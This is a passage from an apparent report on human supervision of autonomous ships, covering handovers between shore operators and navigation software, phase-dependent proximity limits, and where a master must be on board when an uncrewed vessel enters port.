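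Tightening supervision on the way into port can fail in two visible ways. Either nobody accepts the request for an operator, or the incoming operator accepts before understanding the traffic. The remedy is to send the request early, while the ship still has room to wait. At 12 knots, a request made 30 minutes before the harbour approach comes six nautical miles out. The incoming operator can watch for 15 of those minutes before taking control, and if nobody has accepted by a set point, the ship can slow down or turn back towards open water.

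Relaxing supervision when handing the watch to the software is less noticeable and probably more dangerous. The officer leaves the bridge, or the operator turns to the next ship, believing that the software is keeping the lookout. If it isn't, there may be no alarm. Lehtovaara and Tervo's checklist is meant for this handover, and an operator ashore should have one too. The system should also block the handover if a sensor is down or a vessel is already too close.

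A setting chosen for one phase of a voyage may be wrong for the next if nobody changes it. Suppose a navigator uses tactical control in the open ocean to keep other ships two miles away. In a channel half a mile wide, that setting would cause constant alarms or stop the ship. Leaving a harbour setting of 200 metres in place at sea would be worse, because the ship would pass other vessels far too closely without any warning. Tying these limits to the voyage phase would prevent both mistakes, provided the person in charge sees and confirms each new value.

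If a mooring crew boards an uncrewed ship for the port stay before it enters the harbour, the MASS Code would require the master to be on board as well, so command would have to pass from shore to ship at the port entrance. Read literally, the rule might apply when only a harbour pilot boards. An owner could put a master on board further out, in open water, or ask the flag state to accept a master ashore for the last few miles. The first requires a boat trip and some hours of a captain's time. The second avoids a change of command in the busiest part of the voyage, but leaves the people on board under a master who can reach them only through the data link.
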